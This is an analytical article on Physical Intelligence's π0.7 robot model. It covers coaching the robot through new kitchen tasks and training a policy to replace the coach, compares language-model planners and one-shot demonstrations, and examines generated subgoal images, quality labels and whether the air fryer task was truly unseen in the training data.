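Staff would log the time taken and the number of instructions, repeats and corrections for every run, because two robots that finish the same job are not equally capable if one needed five instructions and the other thirty. People scoring the videos should watch them without sound so that they don't know which condition they are seeing.

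Such an experiment would need a fair number of runs, because even with 30 per condition and success rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be chance. But each run takes at most five minutes, so the 150 runs for the five conditions in the table would take at most 12.5 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the kitchen.

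## Replacing the human coach

If a person has to talk the robot through every run, coaching saves little labour. Physical Intelligence therefore used recordings of coached runs to train a high-level policy to take the coach's place. Whenever a coach speaks, the recording captures what the robot's cameras saw, what the job was, what the coach had said so far and what the coach said next. The policy learns to predict the next instruction from the rest:

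$$(o_t,\ \ell,\ \hat{\ell}_1, \dots, \hat{\ell}_k) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{\ell}_{k+1}$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observations at time $t$, $\ell$ is the task text, $\hat{\ell}_1$ to $\hat{\ell}_k$ are the instructions given so far, and $\hat{\ell}_{k+1}$ is the next one. Ai and colleagues describe this mapping but give no worked example. The example below applies it to the coach's published air fryer instructions, just after the fryer opens.

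| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Observations | camera views of the open fryer, with the potato still outside it; the positions of the robot's joints |
| Task | load a sweet potato into the air fryer |
| Past subtask instructions | the coach's first two: take hold of the fryer's handle, then pull the fryer open, both using the left gripper |
| Output to learn | "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand" |

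When the robot works alone, the policy's output replaces the coach's words in π0.7's prompt, and π0.7 turns it into movement as before.

The policy's list of past instructions matters in a task that Ai and colleagues call "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", in which the robot moves a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. Both doors may be closed before the robot starts and after it finishes, with the plate out of sight. The camera views could then look nearly the same, but the list is empty at the start and full at the end.

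The policy also has to learn when to give a new instruction. A coach says nothing while a step is going well, so the policy needs a way to leave an instruction in place. It might repeat the current instruction or run only when a step ends. Ai and colleagues don't explain which they chose, but they do say that π0.7 keeps following the latest instruction while the policy runs.

Coached runs are probably better training data for replacing the coach than teleoperated ones, because they can show the mistakes the policy will have to handle without a coach. A skilled teleoperator makes few of these mistakes. In a coached run, π0.7 moves the arms, so the recording can include its slipped grasps and what the coach said about them.

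The policy also learns the coach's wording, which can greatly affect π0.7's performance. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from April 2026, quotes company researcher Lucy Shi on an early air fryer experiment that succeeded only 5% of the time. Shi says the rate rose to 95% after about half an hour of refining how the team explained the task to the model. Her quoted remarks don't include the number of attempts or specify whether the explanation was a single prompt or a series of steps. But if wording can make that much difference, part of a coach's work is finding phrases that work with π0.7, and a policy trained on the successful runs would reuse them.

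### Results on five tasks

Ai and colleagues compared live coaching with the trained autonomous policy on five tasks: scooping rice into a cooker, moving the plate from microwave to fridge, loading the air fryer, unloading it, and toasting a bagel. They write that the policy could "roughly match" live coaching on all five, and use "closely match" in the chart's caption. The bars show average task progress without printed values, and Ai and colleagues do not identify any task where the policy lagged.

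The result is encouraging, because the policy replaced a person who could watch, wait and rephrase. But task progress is a lenient measure of planning. The microwave task is scored out of six points, four of them for opening and closing the two doors. A robot that did everything except close the doors would still score 67%. A policy that often skipped a step could therefore average not far below the coach.

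The comparison may also have favoured the policy. Ai and colleagues say the coached score comes from the episodes they collected by prompting the model, which seem to be the same episodes they used to train the policy. If those included early runs, when the coach was still learning which prompts worked, a practised coach might have scored higher.

Matching the coach on these tasks may not take much planning either. A coached air fryer run contains about five instructions. The company says only that staff coached the robot "multiple times", but if that meant ten runs, they would supply only about fifty examples of a coach moving to the next step. Because nearly every run of this job follows the same order, a policy could do well by memorising five sentences and learning when to move from one to the next, without being able to work out the steps of any other job.

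The policy also cannot improve the robot's movements. If π0.7 drops the potato in one coached run out of five, it will probably drop it about as often when the policy gives the instructions. In the company's video of an autonomous air fryer run, π0.7 worked without a coach but received generated subgoal images as an additional aid.

### What still needs a person

The trained policy removes the need for a live coach, and the company built it without new teleoperation. This saves effort, because teleoperation takes a skilled operator and special equipment, whereas a coach only has to talk. If ten coached runs were enough and each took the full five minutes, coaching the robot through a new job would take 50 minutes, plus the time to reset the kitchen and train the policy.

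Someone still has to coach each new job several times before the robot can do it alone. Ai and colleagues write that the method lets π0.7 perform "fully unseen, long-horizon tasks". The movements were unseen, since the training data contained no robot recordings of these tasks before the coaching began, but the instructions were not, because staff had coached all five tasks. The paper includes no test of the policy on a job that nobody had coached. A simple test would be to train the policy on four of the tasks and try it on the fifth.

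In the article that BusinessGhana reposted, Sergey Levine, one of the paper's authors, said, "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'". After the coaching experiment, the company had a system that could attempt roughly that from one command, because a person had already talked the robot through toasting a bagel. Levine's remark still applies to appliances that nobody has explained to the robot.

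The missing ability is therefore planning, which means working out the steps of an unfamiliar job, checking whether each one worked, and changing course if it didn't. The Decoder notes that π0.7 does not yet do this on its own, and the company leaves it to future models. Since π0.7's release, other groups have tested replacing the coach with a general language model that directs the robot, or with a single physical demonstration.

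### A general language model as planner

The idea of using language models to plan for robots is older than the VLA. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces it to SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. SayCan's language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", and separate software moved the robot. At the time, movement was a bigger obstacle than planning. In π0.7's air fryer failure, planning seems to be the bigger obstacle, because the robot can perform each step but cannot determine which one comes next.

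GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can plan and also control a robot directly by specifying where the gripper should go. According to Williams, it briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot manipulation, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. But so far Astra looks much better at planning than at moving a robot. If it were good at both, there would be little reason to pair it with a model like π0.7.

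*VICTR* (2026), a paper on teaching VLAs from examples, includes a pilot study of this. Astra received the instruction, live images from three cameras and the positions of the arms. It then chose one to three seconds of movement, looked at the result, and chose again. The study concludes that Astra is already a capable planner for manipulation and that physical execution is the bottleneck. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) similarly reports that an earlier RoboDojo evaluation found strengths in understanding the task and limitations in precise control.

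The same pattern shows up in simple trials. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Neither task needs much planning, but fitting the puzzle piece requires fine control of position and force.

A test with a simulated humanoid robot is closer to the air fryer task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, led with 61 successes in 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts,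 and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. "Put the dish from the table into the dishwasher rack" is already nearly a complete plan, so the models probably failed at carrying it out. With a coach, π0.7 could do a comparable job on a real robot.

This weakness may not last. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0, in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The newer version also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both the reasoning and the movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot.

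The most relevant tests for π0.7's planning gap, though, are those in which a language model directs a VLA. In Anthropic's tests of this setup, the combined system usually did worse than the VLA alone, although the best language models recovered most of the loss. On tasks that the VLA could not do by itself, the strongest models produced a net gain. If the finding carries over to π0.7, a language model should help with unfamiliar jobs, such as the air fryer task that π0.7 can't do by itself, but might reduce performance on familiar ones, such as taking out the trash, which it already does from one command.

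The robotics company Galbot paired Astra with π0.5. Its paper, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), reports a 48% success rate for the pair on part of RoboDojo. Astra could correct which object the robot was aiming for and set up the contact between gripper and object before π0.5 took over, so the 48% reflects Astra's help with the physical work as well as the planning.

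π0.7 might be a better partner for such a planner, because it followed a human coach far better than π0.5 did. A planner is only useful if the model below it can act on what it says. But Galbot tested π0.5, and its result cannot settle how well the same arrangement would work with π0.7.

Performance also depends heavily on how the planner passes on its decisions. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder of two tests when it watched through the cameras and controlled the arms directly, but in only 25% on the easier test when it chose from a set of ready-made movements using text descriptions. Text may leave out details that the planner needs, or the ready-made movements may not fit the scene. The second problem is smaller with π0.7, because it adapts each movement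 to what its cameras show, but it would still depend on the planner to notice when a step had failed.

Speed is another obstacle, though a smaller one for planning than for direct control. In one of Galbot's simulated walking tests, 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The researchers paused the simulation during these calls, which took more than two and three-quarter hours in total. A planner for the air fryer might need to give only five instructions. At 40 seconds each, those would take three minutes and twenty seconds to generate, and π0.7 can keep working on the current instruction while the planner produces the next.

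Monitoring is harder. A coach sees at once that the gripper has slipped off the handle, but a planner that takes 40 seconds to assess the scene may respond long after the mistake. Checking more often would help, but each check costs money. Direct control by Astra costs about $5 per episode, according to Toropov. In Galbot's tests, Astra paired with a VLA used 625 million tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) over 50 RoboDojo attempts, compared with 1.13 billion under direct control. That is still about 12.5 million per attempt.

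### A single demonstration

The other alternative is to show the robot what to do. In August 2026, the American company Generalist presented GEN-1.5, a robot model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains that a person performs the task with a pair of handheld grippers that record the sensor data and movements. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, alongside what the robot is currently seeing, and the model continues from there without further training.

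On ten short tasks, such as opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training updates using five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. These success rates on short tasks aren't comparable with the task progress that Ai and colleagues report for π0.7 on longer ones.

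A demonstration mainly helps by showing the robot how to move. Generalist gives the example of fitting two Lego bricks together, which is far easier to show than to describe. The air fryer attempt exposed a different weakness, since π0.7 mainly lacked the order and timing of the steps.

A demonstration of a whole job would also show the order of the steps, if it fitted into the model's memory. Generalist tried a two-step version, giving GEN-1.5 separate demonstrations of unzipping a pencil pouch and taking money out of it. The model did one and then the other, adding movements in between that were in neither recording. For the air fryer's five steps, demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds each would total 15 to 60 seconds. The longer ones would not fit in the 30-second memory, which also has to hold the robot's recent observations. A person would also still have to plan the job by choosing the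 demonstrations.

It is also unclear how new a task can be before one demonstration stops being enough. Generalist itself compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from 极客公园, another Chinese technology outlet, reports a caution from Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, that success from one demonstration depends on how far the task is from the model's training data. If the test zippers and jars closely resembled ones the model had seen, success with them would be weak evidence that it can learn unfamiliar tasks. The article adds that all the main figures come from Generalist and that long tasks and completely unfamiliar scenes remain untested.

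Language models can also learn from demonstrations. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task. Astra then directed a robot arm through the same task on its first attempt. A video like this could show a planner the steps of an unfamiliar job without anyone having to describe them.

π0.7 could not use such a recording directly, because its prompt has no place for one. The closest thing it accepts is a set of subgoal images, which leave out the movements. An older model from the same company offers some reason to think that this could change: in the *VICTR* experiments, demonstrations helped π0.5 more than they helped Astra.

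## Dependence on generated images and quality labels

Besides a coach's instructions, π0.7's prompt can include generated subgoal images and labels that specify a fast, clean run. Physical Intelligence sets the labels in every ordinary run and adds the images in some, including the air fryer run that it showed without a coach. The robot may therefore still be getting considerable help when nobody is coaching it.

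### How the generator learns to draw a goal

The image generator learns from recordings that have a written label for each step. Every training example pairs a moment during a step with the end of that step:

$$(o_t,\ \hat{\ell}_t,\ m) \;\rightarrow\; o_{\text{end}}$$

Here $o_t$ is the view from three cameras at time $t$, $\hat{\ell}_t$ is the subtask instruction, $m$ is the episode metadata, and $o_{\text{end}}$ is the view from the same cameras at the end of the subtask. For "open the fridge door", the target would be three pictures of the open fridge. The main camera's picture mostly shows where the objects should end up. The wrist cameras' pictures show what the arm and gripper should be doing, such as how the fingers close around the handle, which the instruction doesn't specify.

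Ai and colleagues found that the quality of the step labels, especially the accuracy of their start and end times, had a large effect on the generated images. If a label puts the end of "open the fridge door" two seconds late, the target image may show the robot already reaching for the food, and the generator learns to generate an image of the wrong moment.

The generator started from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model with two halves of equal size, one that interprets the scene and text and one that produces the images. BAGEL had already been trained on a huge number of web images, and the company mixed public image-editing and video datasets into the new training to preserve what it had learned. The generator can therefore produce a plausible image of the result of a step that the robot has never performed.

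The generator draws the end of whatever step the instruction names. It does no planning, since its listed inputs include neither the text of the whole job nor a history of earlier steps. If a coach said "close the air fryer" too early, the generator would presumably draw a closed fryer with the potato still on the counter.

### Where the images mattered

The benefit of the images varied widely between tests.

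| Test | Reported effect of adding generated images |
|---|---|
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | critical for success |
| Folding shirts on the UR5e | significant improvement |
| Coached kitchen tasks | improvement on top of coaching |
| Picking up objects from indirect descriptions | further improvement |
| New short tasks, such as pressing a plunger | roughly none |

The first row comes from an experiment on dataset bias, which arises when the robot in the training data always does the same thing in a given scene. Suppose every recording that begins in front of a closed fridge and a closed microwave shows food going from the fridge to the microwave. The model can then predict the movement from the camera views alone. Using the instruction doesn't improve its predictions during training, so it may perform the usual task whatever the instruction is.

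Physical Intelligence tested for this by reversing two familiar jobs. In the table-clearing job, or "bussing", the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash bin and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. The other job was normally to move food from the fridge to the microwave. The robot had to move it from the microwave to the fridge, and the company had collected no data for that direction.

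In reversed bussing, each object put in the reversed place earns one of twelve points, so a robot that followed its training would score zero, and one that sorted at random would average about 50%. In the microwave task, however, four of the six points are for opening and closing doors, and the published rubric doesn't require the doors to be opened in any particular order. A robot that opened and closed the fridge and then the microwave, as in training, could apparently earn 67% without moving the food.

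Ai and colleagues chart task progress for both jobs but don't print values on the bars. They report in the text that π0.7 improved significantly on the older models in both, and that generated images were "critical for success" in the microwave task. They credit the overall result to better language following. The bussing result supports this explanation more strongly than the microwave result, where language without images was evidently not enough.

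Lack of skill probably mattered less than having to do familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. One of the training labels that Ai and colleagues show is "pick up the plate of food in the microwave", from a job that ends at the dining table, so π0.7 had some practice at taking food out. Reversed bussing changes only where each object goes, while the reversed microwave job changes which door to open first and every step after that.

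A subgoal image may overcome the bias better than a written instruction because π0.7 learned to rely on images during training. The subgoal image in a training example nearly always helped to predict the next movement, even in scenes where the instruction was redundant. This explanation fits the results, but the company did not test it directly.

The microwave task was also one of the five on which a trained high-level policy roughly matched live coaching. Ai and colleagues don't say whether π0.7 received generated images in that comparison. If it did, the autonomous result is partly due to the image generator.

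The new short tasks, such as using a French press, leave less for an image to clarify. The press has one plunger that moves in one direction, so a picture of the plunger at the bottom adds little to the instruction "press the plunger". Images seem to help most when the instruction doesn't specify the grip or the arrangement of objects, or when the model would otherwise default to a routine it learned in training.

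### The cost in hardware and time

Generating the images takes far more computing power than controlling the robot. The generator refines its three pictures over 25 rounds while processing nearly 10,000 tokens. To speed this up, the company split the work across four Nvidia H100 data-centre processors and used less precise arithmetic for the largest calculations. One set of pictures still takes 1.25 seconds. π0.7 itself needs one H100, so generating images raises the total to five.

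π0.7 is due a new set of generated images at least every four seconds. A five-minute kitchen run would therefore need at least 75 sets if the four seconds are counted from when the generator starts a set, or at least 57 if they are counted from when it finishes one. Physical Intelligence chose the interval to match SuSIE, an earlier robot system that also used generated goal images, and reports no tests of shorter or longer intervals.

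Subgoal images also slow down π0.7 itself, because it must process them before choosing a movement. With three cameras and neither memory nor subgoal images, it takes 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk of movements, compared with up to 127 milliseconds when both are added. Ai and colleagues do not report the effects of memory and subgoal images separately, so the images' share of the increase is unknown.

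This delay is manageable. At 50 steps a second, the robot makes about six steps in 127 milliseconds, using movements from the previous chunk. The team trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that it could join each new chunk smoothly to the last. The worst case leaves a margin of 113 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence has offered to run its latest models in the cloud since October 2026, where network delay would use up some of that margin.

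### Wrong and outdated pictures

The robot keeps moving while the image generator runs, so it sometimes acts on an outdated image. When a coach changes the instruction from "open the air fryer" to "pick up the sweet potato", π0.7 can use the new words almost immediately, but the matching images arrive about 1.25 seconds later, after some 62 movement steps. Until then, the prompt combines the new instruction with an image of an open fryer.

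The robot would probably hesitate briefly if its subgoal image showed an open fryer when the fryer was already open, because the image would look almost identical to the current view. Some of the real subgoal images in training looked that way too, since they came from a fraction of a second ahead, and the right response to them was to move very little.

Generated images can also go out of date during a step. The system generates a new image every four seconds and takes 1.25 seconds to do so, so the robot may be following an image based on a view more than five seconds old. If the potato has rolled away, the image may show the gripper closing where the potato used to be. π0.7 may correct itself using its live camera images, but these now conflict with the generated one.

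A picture that was wrong from the start could do more harm. If two potatoes lie on the counter, the generator might draw the gripper holding one and, four seconds later, draw it holding the other, which could make the robot turn back halfway. The generator might also draw a grip that the arm cannot reach, or a handle on a fryer that has none.

π0.7's training paired generated images with the movements the robot had actually made, so the model could learn to ignore unreliable details in flawed images. This helps with blurred edges and distorted fingers, but probably less with a convincing picture of the wrong action, because nothing in the picture looks unusual.

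Ai and colleagues do not measure these effects. They give no error rate for the generated images and report no tests with deliberately wrong or delayed ones. Their comparisons of runs with and without images show only the net effect, which could hide some harm. On the new short tasks, for instance, the images may have made no difference to any attempt, or they may have rescued some and spoiled about as many others. Delaying each new image by one, two or four seconds would show how sensitive the robot is to delay, and substituting an image from another step would show how readily it follows a wrong one.

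### What the quality labels add

The episode metadata adds only a few words and numbers to the prompt while the robot runs, but it affects performance on jobs that π0.7 already knows. The company compared the full model with a version that had no metadata in its prompt. The full model did better on all four jobs tested: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and assembling a cardboard box.

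The difference was larger in throughput (successes per hour) than in success rate, though Ai and colleagues again give no values. This makes sense because the speed label specifies a fast run. Without it, the model reproduces some mixture of fast and slow runs, so it may finish the job but take longer.

For some dexterous tasks, the company also amplified the labels with a technique called classifier-free guidance. In each of the five rounds of flow matching, π0.7 can compute its adjustment to the random numbers twice, once with the labels and once without, and then exaggerate the difference:

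$$v = v_{\text{labels}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{labels}} - v_{\text{no labels}})$$

Here $v$ is the adjustment that π0.7 makes, and $\beta$ sets how much the effect of the labels is exaggerated. The company used $\beta$ values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. If one of the numbers would change by 10 with the labels and by 8 without them, a $\beta$ of 1.7 makes it change by 13.4. The robot's movements then resemble the highly rated recordings more closely than they would with an ordinary prompt.

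All four tasks in the metadata test were in the training data. Ai and colleagues report no such test on the air fryer or any other new task, so nobody outside the company can tell how much metadata helps π0.7 generalize. The single-command air fryer attempt failed even though it presumably had metadata, since the company writes that it always includes it.

### Why more data can make the model worse

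Another experiment shows why the company needs the labels in training. The company ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality, then made four datasets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them. It trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with metadata and one without.

With metadata, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the demonstrations' average quality fell. More data could make the model worse without metadata. The Decoder reports this as a decline, a slightly stronger claim than the paper's wording that performance "can" degrade.

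The decline follows from imitation learning. A model without labels cannot tell which demonstrations it should copy, so it learns a mixture of all of them. As a rough illustration, let $w$ be the share of good demonstrations, and suppose that copying a good one succeeds with probability $s_{\text{good}}$ and copying a poor one with probability $s_{\text{poor}}$. The success rate is then

$$S = w\,s_{\text{good}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{poor}}$$

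If the two probabilities are 90% and 50%, a model trained only on good demonstrations succeeds 90% of the time. If half of the demonstrations are poor, the success rate falls to 70%. If the demonstrations are labeled by quality, an operator can ask the model to imitate the good ones, which brings the rate back to 90%.

Extra demonstrations also give a model more examples to learn from. Poor ones may be especially useful for showing what a badly crumpled shirt looks like and how to recover from a slipped grasp. Quality labels can let a model learn from the recovery without copying the mistake. Without them, the model learns both, and it improves only if the benefit of the extra examples outweighs the harm from the mistakes.

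Mixing can also spoil a single fold. If one demonstrator starts with the sleeves and another folds the shirt in half first, a model trained on both methods without labels to separate them might begin with one and switch to the other. Flow matching makes the model less likely to blend two grasps into one useless movement, but it does not force the model to stick to one method.

The experiment covers only one job and uses only data from human operators, so it does not directly show how well labels work for failed autonomous runs. In a separate comparison, the company left out the autonomous runs recorded during evaluations, and performance fell on the same four jobs as in the metadata test. Including these runs, which varied in quality, therefore improved performance when labels were used.

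### Who writes the labels

People have to assign the quality scores and mistake labels, deciding whether a folded shirt deserves a 3 or a 5 and marking the part of the run where the robot missed a grasp.

Ai and colleagues describe this annotation as coarse. They do not report how many people did the scoring, how long it took or how often two people gave the same score. Agreement matters because the operator always requests a quality of 5 when the robot runs. If one annotator gives a 5 to any finished fold and another only to a perfect one, a request for a 5 becomes less precise.

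The company presents quality labelling as an alternative to filtering, in which engineers keep the best recordings and discard the rest. Ai and colleagues object that filtering is laborious, has to be redone for each task and wastes useful data. Labelling avoids the waste, but it is less clear that it saves labour, because people still have to judge the recordings.

Annotators at least have to label each recording only once, whereas coaching starts again with each new long job. The operator can then ask for a quality of 5 on any job, including one that nobody has recorded.

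## Whether the new tasks were really new

Physical Intelligence calls the air fryer task new because its staff collected no demonstrations of it. The model could still have learned from recordings that other people made, or from recordings of another job that involved an air fryer. Its success with coaching would be unusual for a robot model if it combined skills from separate jobs, but not if it adapted a stored example of the same job.

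### What the company found in its data

After the experiment, the company searched for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers. In the web article, Ai and colleagues write that the size and variety of the training set made this hard. They found two episodes from a home, which they describe as a robot closing an air fryer. One is labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter". They also found material in DROID, a public dataset of recordings made with a Franka arm, a common research robot.

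The second label describes putting the basket on the counter, not closing anything. The basket has to be out of the fryer for that, and the label may cover only part of a longer episode. If the robot pulled the basket out itself, the company's own recordings also include something close to opening an air fryer. Neither label mentions putting food in.

The Decoder attributes this search to the technical report, but it appears only in the web article. In the paper, Ai and colleagues write that their robot data had no episodes of the three long kitchen tasks, "although similar appliances were seen in different contexts" in human data and external datasets. They do not say how closely those examples resembled the tasks.

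Ai and colleagues don't say whether the human data included a video of someone doing the whole job of opening an air fryer, filling it and closing it. Such a video would contain no robot movements, but it could teach π0.7 the order of the steps. It could also teach the image generator, which trained on human video too, how the scene should look after each step. Physical Intelligence thinks general web training probably contributed as well.

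### The bottle in the drawer

The Decoder raises the main outside objection, based on a video that the company published with its search results. In the video, the Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which The Decoder says is structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. In its web article, the company had already said that the episodes it found "look quite different" from what its mobile robot does. It takes this difference as a sign that π0.7 can combine behaviours.

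| | DROID video | Company's home episodes | π0.7's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | one Franka arm | type not named | two arms on a mobile base |
| Object put in | bottle | none mentioned | sweet potato |
| Opening the fryer | yes | possibly | yes |
| Putting something in | yes | not mentioned | yes |
| Closing the fryer | not described | yes | yes |
| Order | open, then put in | unclear | open, pick up, put in, close |

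The two tasks are similar mostly in their plan. In both, the robot opens the same kind of appliance and puts something in. But π0.7 cannot have simply replayed the Franka's movements. The Franka arm has seven joints and each arm of the company's mobile robot has six, so the same joint positions would not produce the same motion. A single arm also has to let go of the drawer before it can pick up the bottle, whereas the coach told π0.7 to use its left gripper for the handle and its right for the potato.

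π0.7 doesn't seem to have recalled the plan either. If it had learned "open the fryer, then put the object in" as a routine that a task description could trigger, the single command should have got it most of the way through the job. Instead, it made false starts and didn't finish. The coach mainly supplied the order and timing of the steps, which π0.7 could have learned from the DROID recording. The recording may still have helped with individual steps, such as finding the handle, once the coach asked for them.

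### How an air fryer got into DROID

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset designed for variety. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 successful episodes in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. They moved a Franka arm around on a wheeled desk and steered it with a virtual reality headset's hand controllers. The recordings total 350 hours, or about 17 seconds per episode.

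The dataset's count of 86 "tasks" is the number of different verbs in the instructions. "Put" counts as one task, whether a bottle goes into an air fryer or a cup goes onto a shelf. Readers therefore can't tell from the task count which appliances the dataset includes.

At each new scene, the collector wrote a list of tasks that could be done there, and software picked one at random for each recording. A collector typically made up to 100 recordings before moving to another scene, so a single kitchen with an air fryer could have produced dozens of air fryer recordings. Physical Intelligence doesn't say how many it found.

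Relevant episodes can be hard to find in DROID because crowd workers wrote the instructions afterwards, up to three for each episode. A text search for "air fryer" would miss an episode if they had all called the appliance a black box or a drawer. At least seven of the people who worked on π0.7, including Sergey Levine, also worked on DROID, but the company describes the results of its search only as the "closest episodes we found".

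### Retrieval, remixing and generalization

The Decoder writes that telling "genuine" generalization, remixing and retrieval apart is becoming the central problem in evaluating robot models. It doesn't define the terms precisely enough to sort a given case. One way to do so is to treat a task as a sequence of steps $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ and compare it with the training data:

- Retrieval: at least one training episode contains all the steps in the right order. The model only has to adjust them to the scene in front of it.
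- Remixing: every step appears somewhere in the training data, but no episode contains the whole sequence.
- Generalization in the strict sense: at least one step appears nowhere in the training data.

By these definitions, loading the air fryer looks like remixing. In the DROID video, a robot opens the drawer, presumably picks up the bottle, and puts it in. In one of the home episodes, a robot closes the drawer. The remixing is modest, though, because the DROID video alone covers most of the job in the right order. If that video also shows the drawer closing afterward, or if a human video shows the whole job, the case becomes retrieval.

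The answer also depends on when two steps count as the same. If a Franka arm putting a bottle in an air fryer counts as the same step as a two-armed robot putting in a potato, the task is remixing at most. If a match requires the same type of robot, the known data may contain no matching example of putting food in an air fryer, in which case the task counts as strict generalization. The Decoder applies a loose standard and the company a strict one, so they can disagree about what the same video shows.

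*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) argues that calling a task "unseen" is vague and presents RADAR, a method for making the standard explicit. RADAR retrieves training data, and a vision-language model compares it with the test task along a fixed list of possible differences. The model then classifies the test as familiar, as requiring visual generalization, or as requiring new behaviour. On one family of tasks, these classifications were 92.5% accurate. For the air fryer, the bottle and the potato might count as a visual difference and the change from one arm to two as a behavioural one, so the company and its critics could argue about specific differences.

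Some of π0.7's other results are hard to explain by retrieval. In the reversed sorting test, where the robot had to put dishes in the trash, copying the most similar recordings would have scored zero, yet π0.7 did far better than its predecessors. This test is therefore better evidence than the air fryer task that the model can combine what it has learned in a new way.

π0.7 also changed its movements to suit different robots. In one task that Ai and colleagues describe, the robot puts shirts in a grocery bag. The people who recorded it used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirts in. On a UR5e with only one arm, π0.7 simply picked up each shirt and placed it in the bag. When folding shirts on a two-armed UR5e, it gripped the cloth from directly above, where the operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. Since π0.7 had trained on UR5e recordings of other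 jobs, it may have learned these techniques there. That would be remixing, with the task coming from one robot and the technique from another.

### Data contamination in language models

The Decoder compares the air fryer dispute to a long-running one about data contamination in language models, which occurs when test questions, or very similar ones, also appear in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect earlier exposure to the answers.

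In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, a form of contamination that is hard to detect. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem as a test question in a different form, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with different wording and a different method.

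A search of part of the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 found semantic duplicates of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. None of the standard filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues split its 250 questions in half and wrote four variants of each question in the first half. They mixed these 500 variants into a training set of 10,000 examples, which matched the rate of duplication they had estimated for real training data. In three models, accuracy on the other half of the questions was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without the variants. The gains from duplicates mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalization, though they caution that these benchmarks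 were imperfect. On the one they paired with MuSR, Olmo 3 was close to guessing throughout.

Something similar could happen with a robot. A few dozen recordings of a drawer-style air fryer might help it cook potatoes or fries and use other appliances with pull-out baskets, but not help it use a toaster oven. Tests on several closely related tasks would then make the model look more general than it is.

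The study also found that training on passages that resembled the test questions but did not duplicate them did not produce that gain. If that holds for robots, a recording of a basket going onto the counter may have contributed little, and the bottle video matters more. But the bottle video is not a full semantic duplicate either, because learning to do that job with a Franka arm would not be enough to do π0.7's job with a different robot.

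The comparison with language models is limited because a robot has to adapt even when it retrieves a memorised movement. A language model can be right by repeating a memorised answer word for word, but a robot that repeated a recorded movement exactly would usually miss, because the fryer and the potato are never in quite the same place.

Other robotics researchers share the concern. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even an "unseen cup" may resemble something in the training data. It recommends that evaluations report how well the training data covered the objects, scenes, instructions and robots across which they claim a model generalizes. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) shows the problem on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark normally used with training data from real robots. The benchmark's rules don't restrict training data, so the researchers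 trained a tiny model for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in simulation under conditions very close to the test's. They conclude that a high score on such a benchmark is not by itself evidence of capability, and suggest that entrants report how close their training data is to the test.

### The company's argument

Ai and colleagues raise the problem themselves, as a "perhaps surprising limitation" of their experiments, and then argue that it matters less than it seems. Their argument has three premises:

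1. With so much varied data, it is practically difficult to determine which tasks are new. A related skill may appear under another label, or in the middle of some other job.
2. The model may mainly be remixing skills from other situations, but that is the essence of compositional generalization.
3. The practical benefit is similar either way, because users can ask for a task without collecting data for it.

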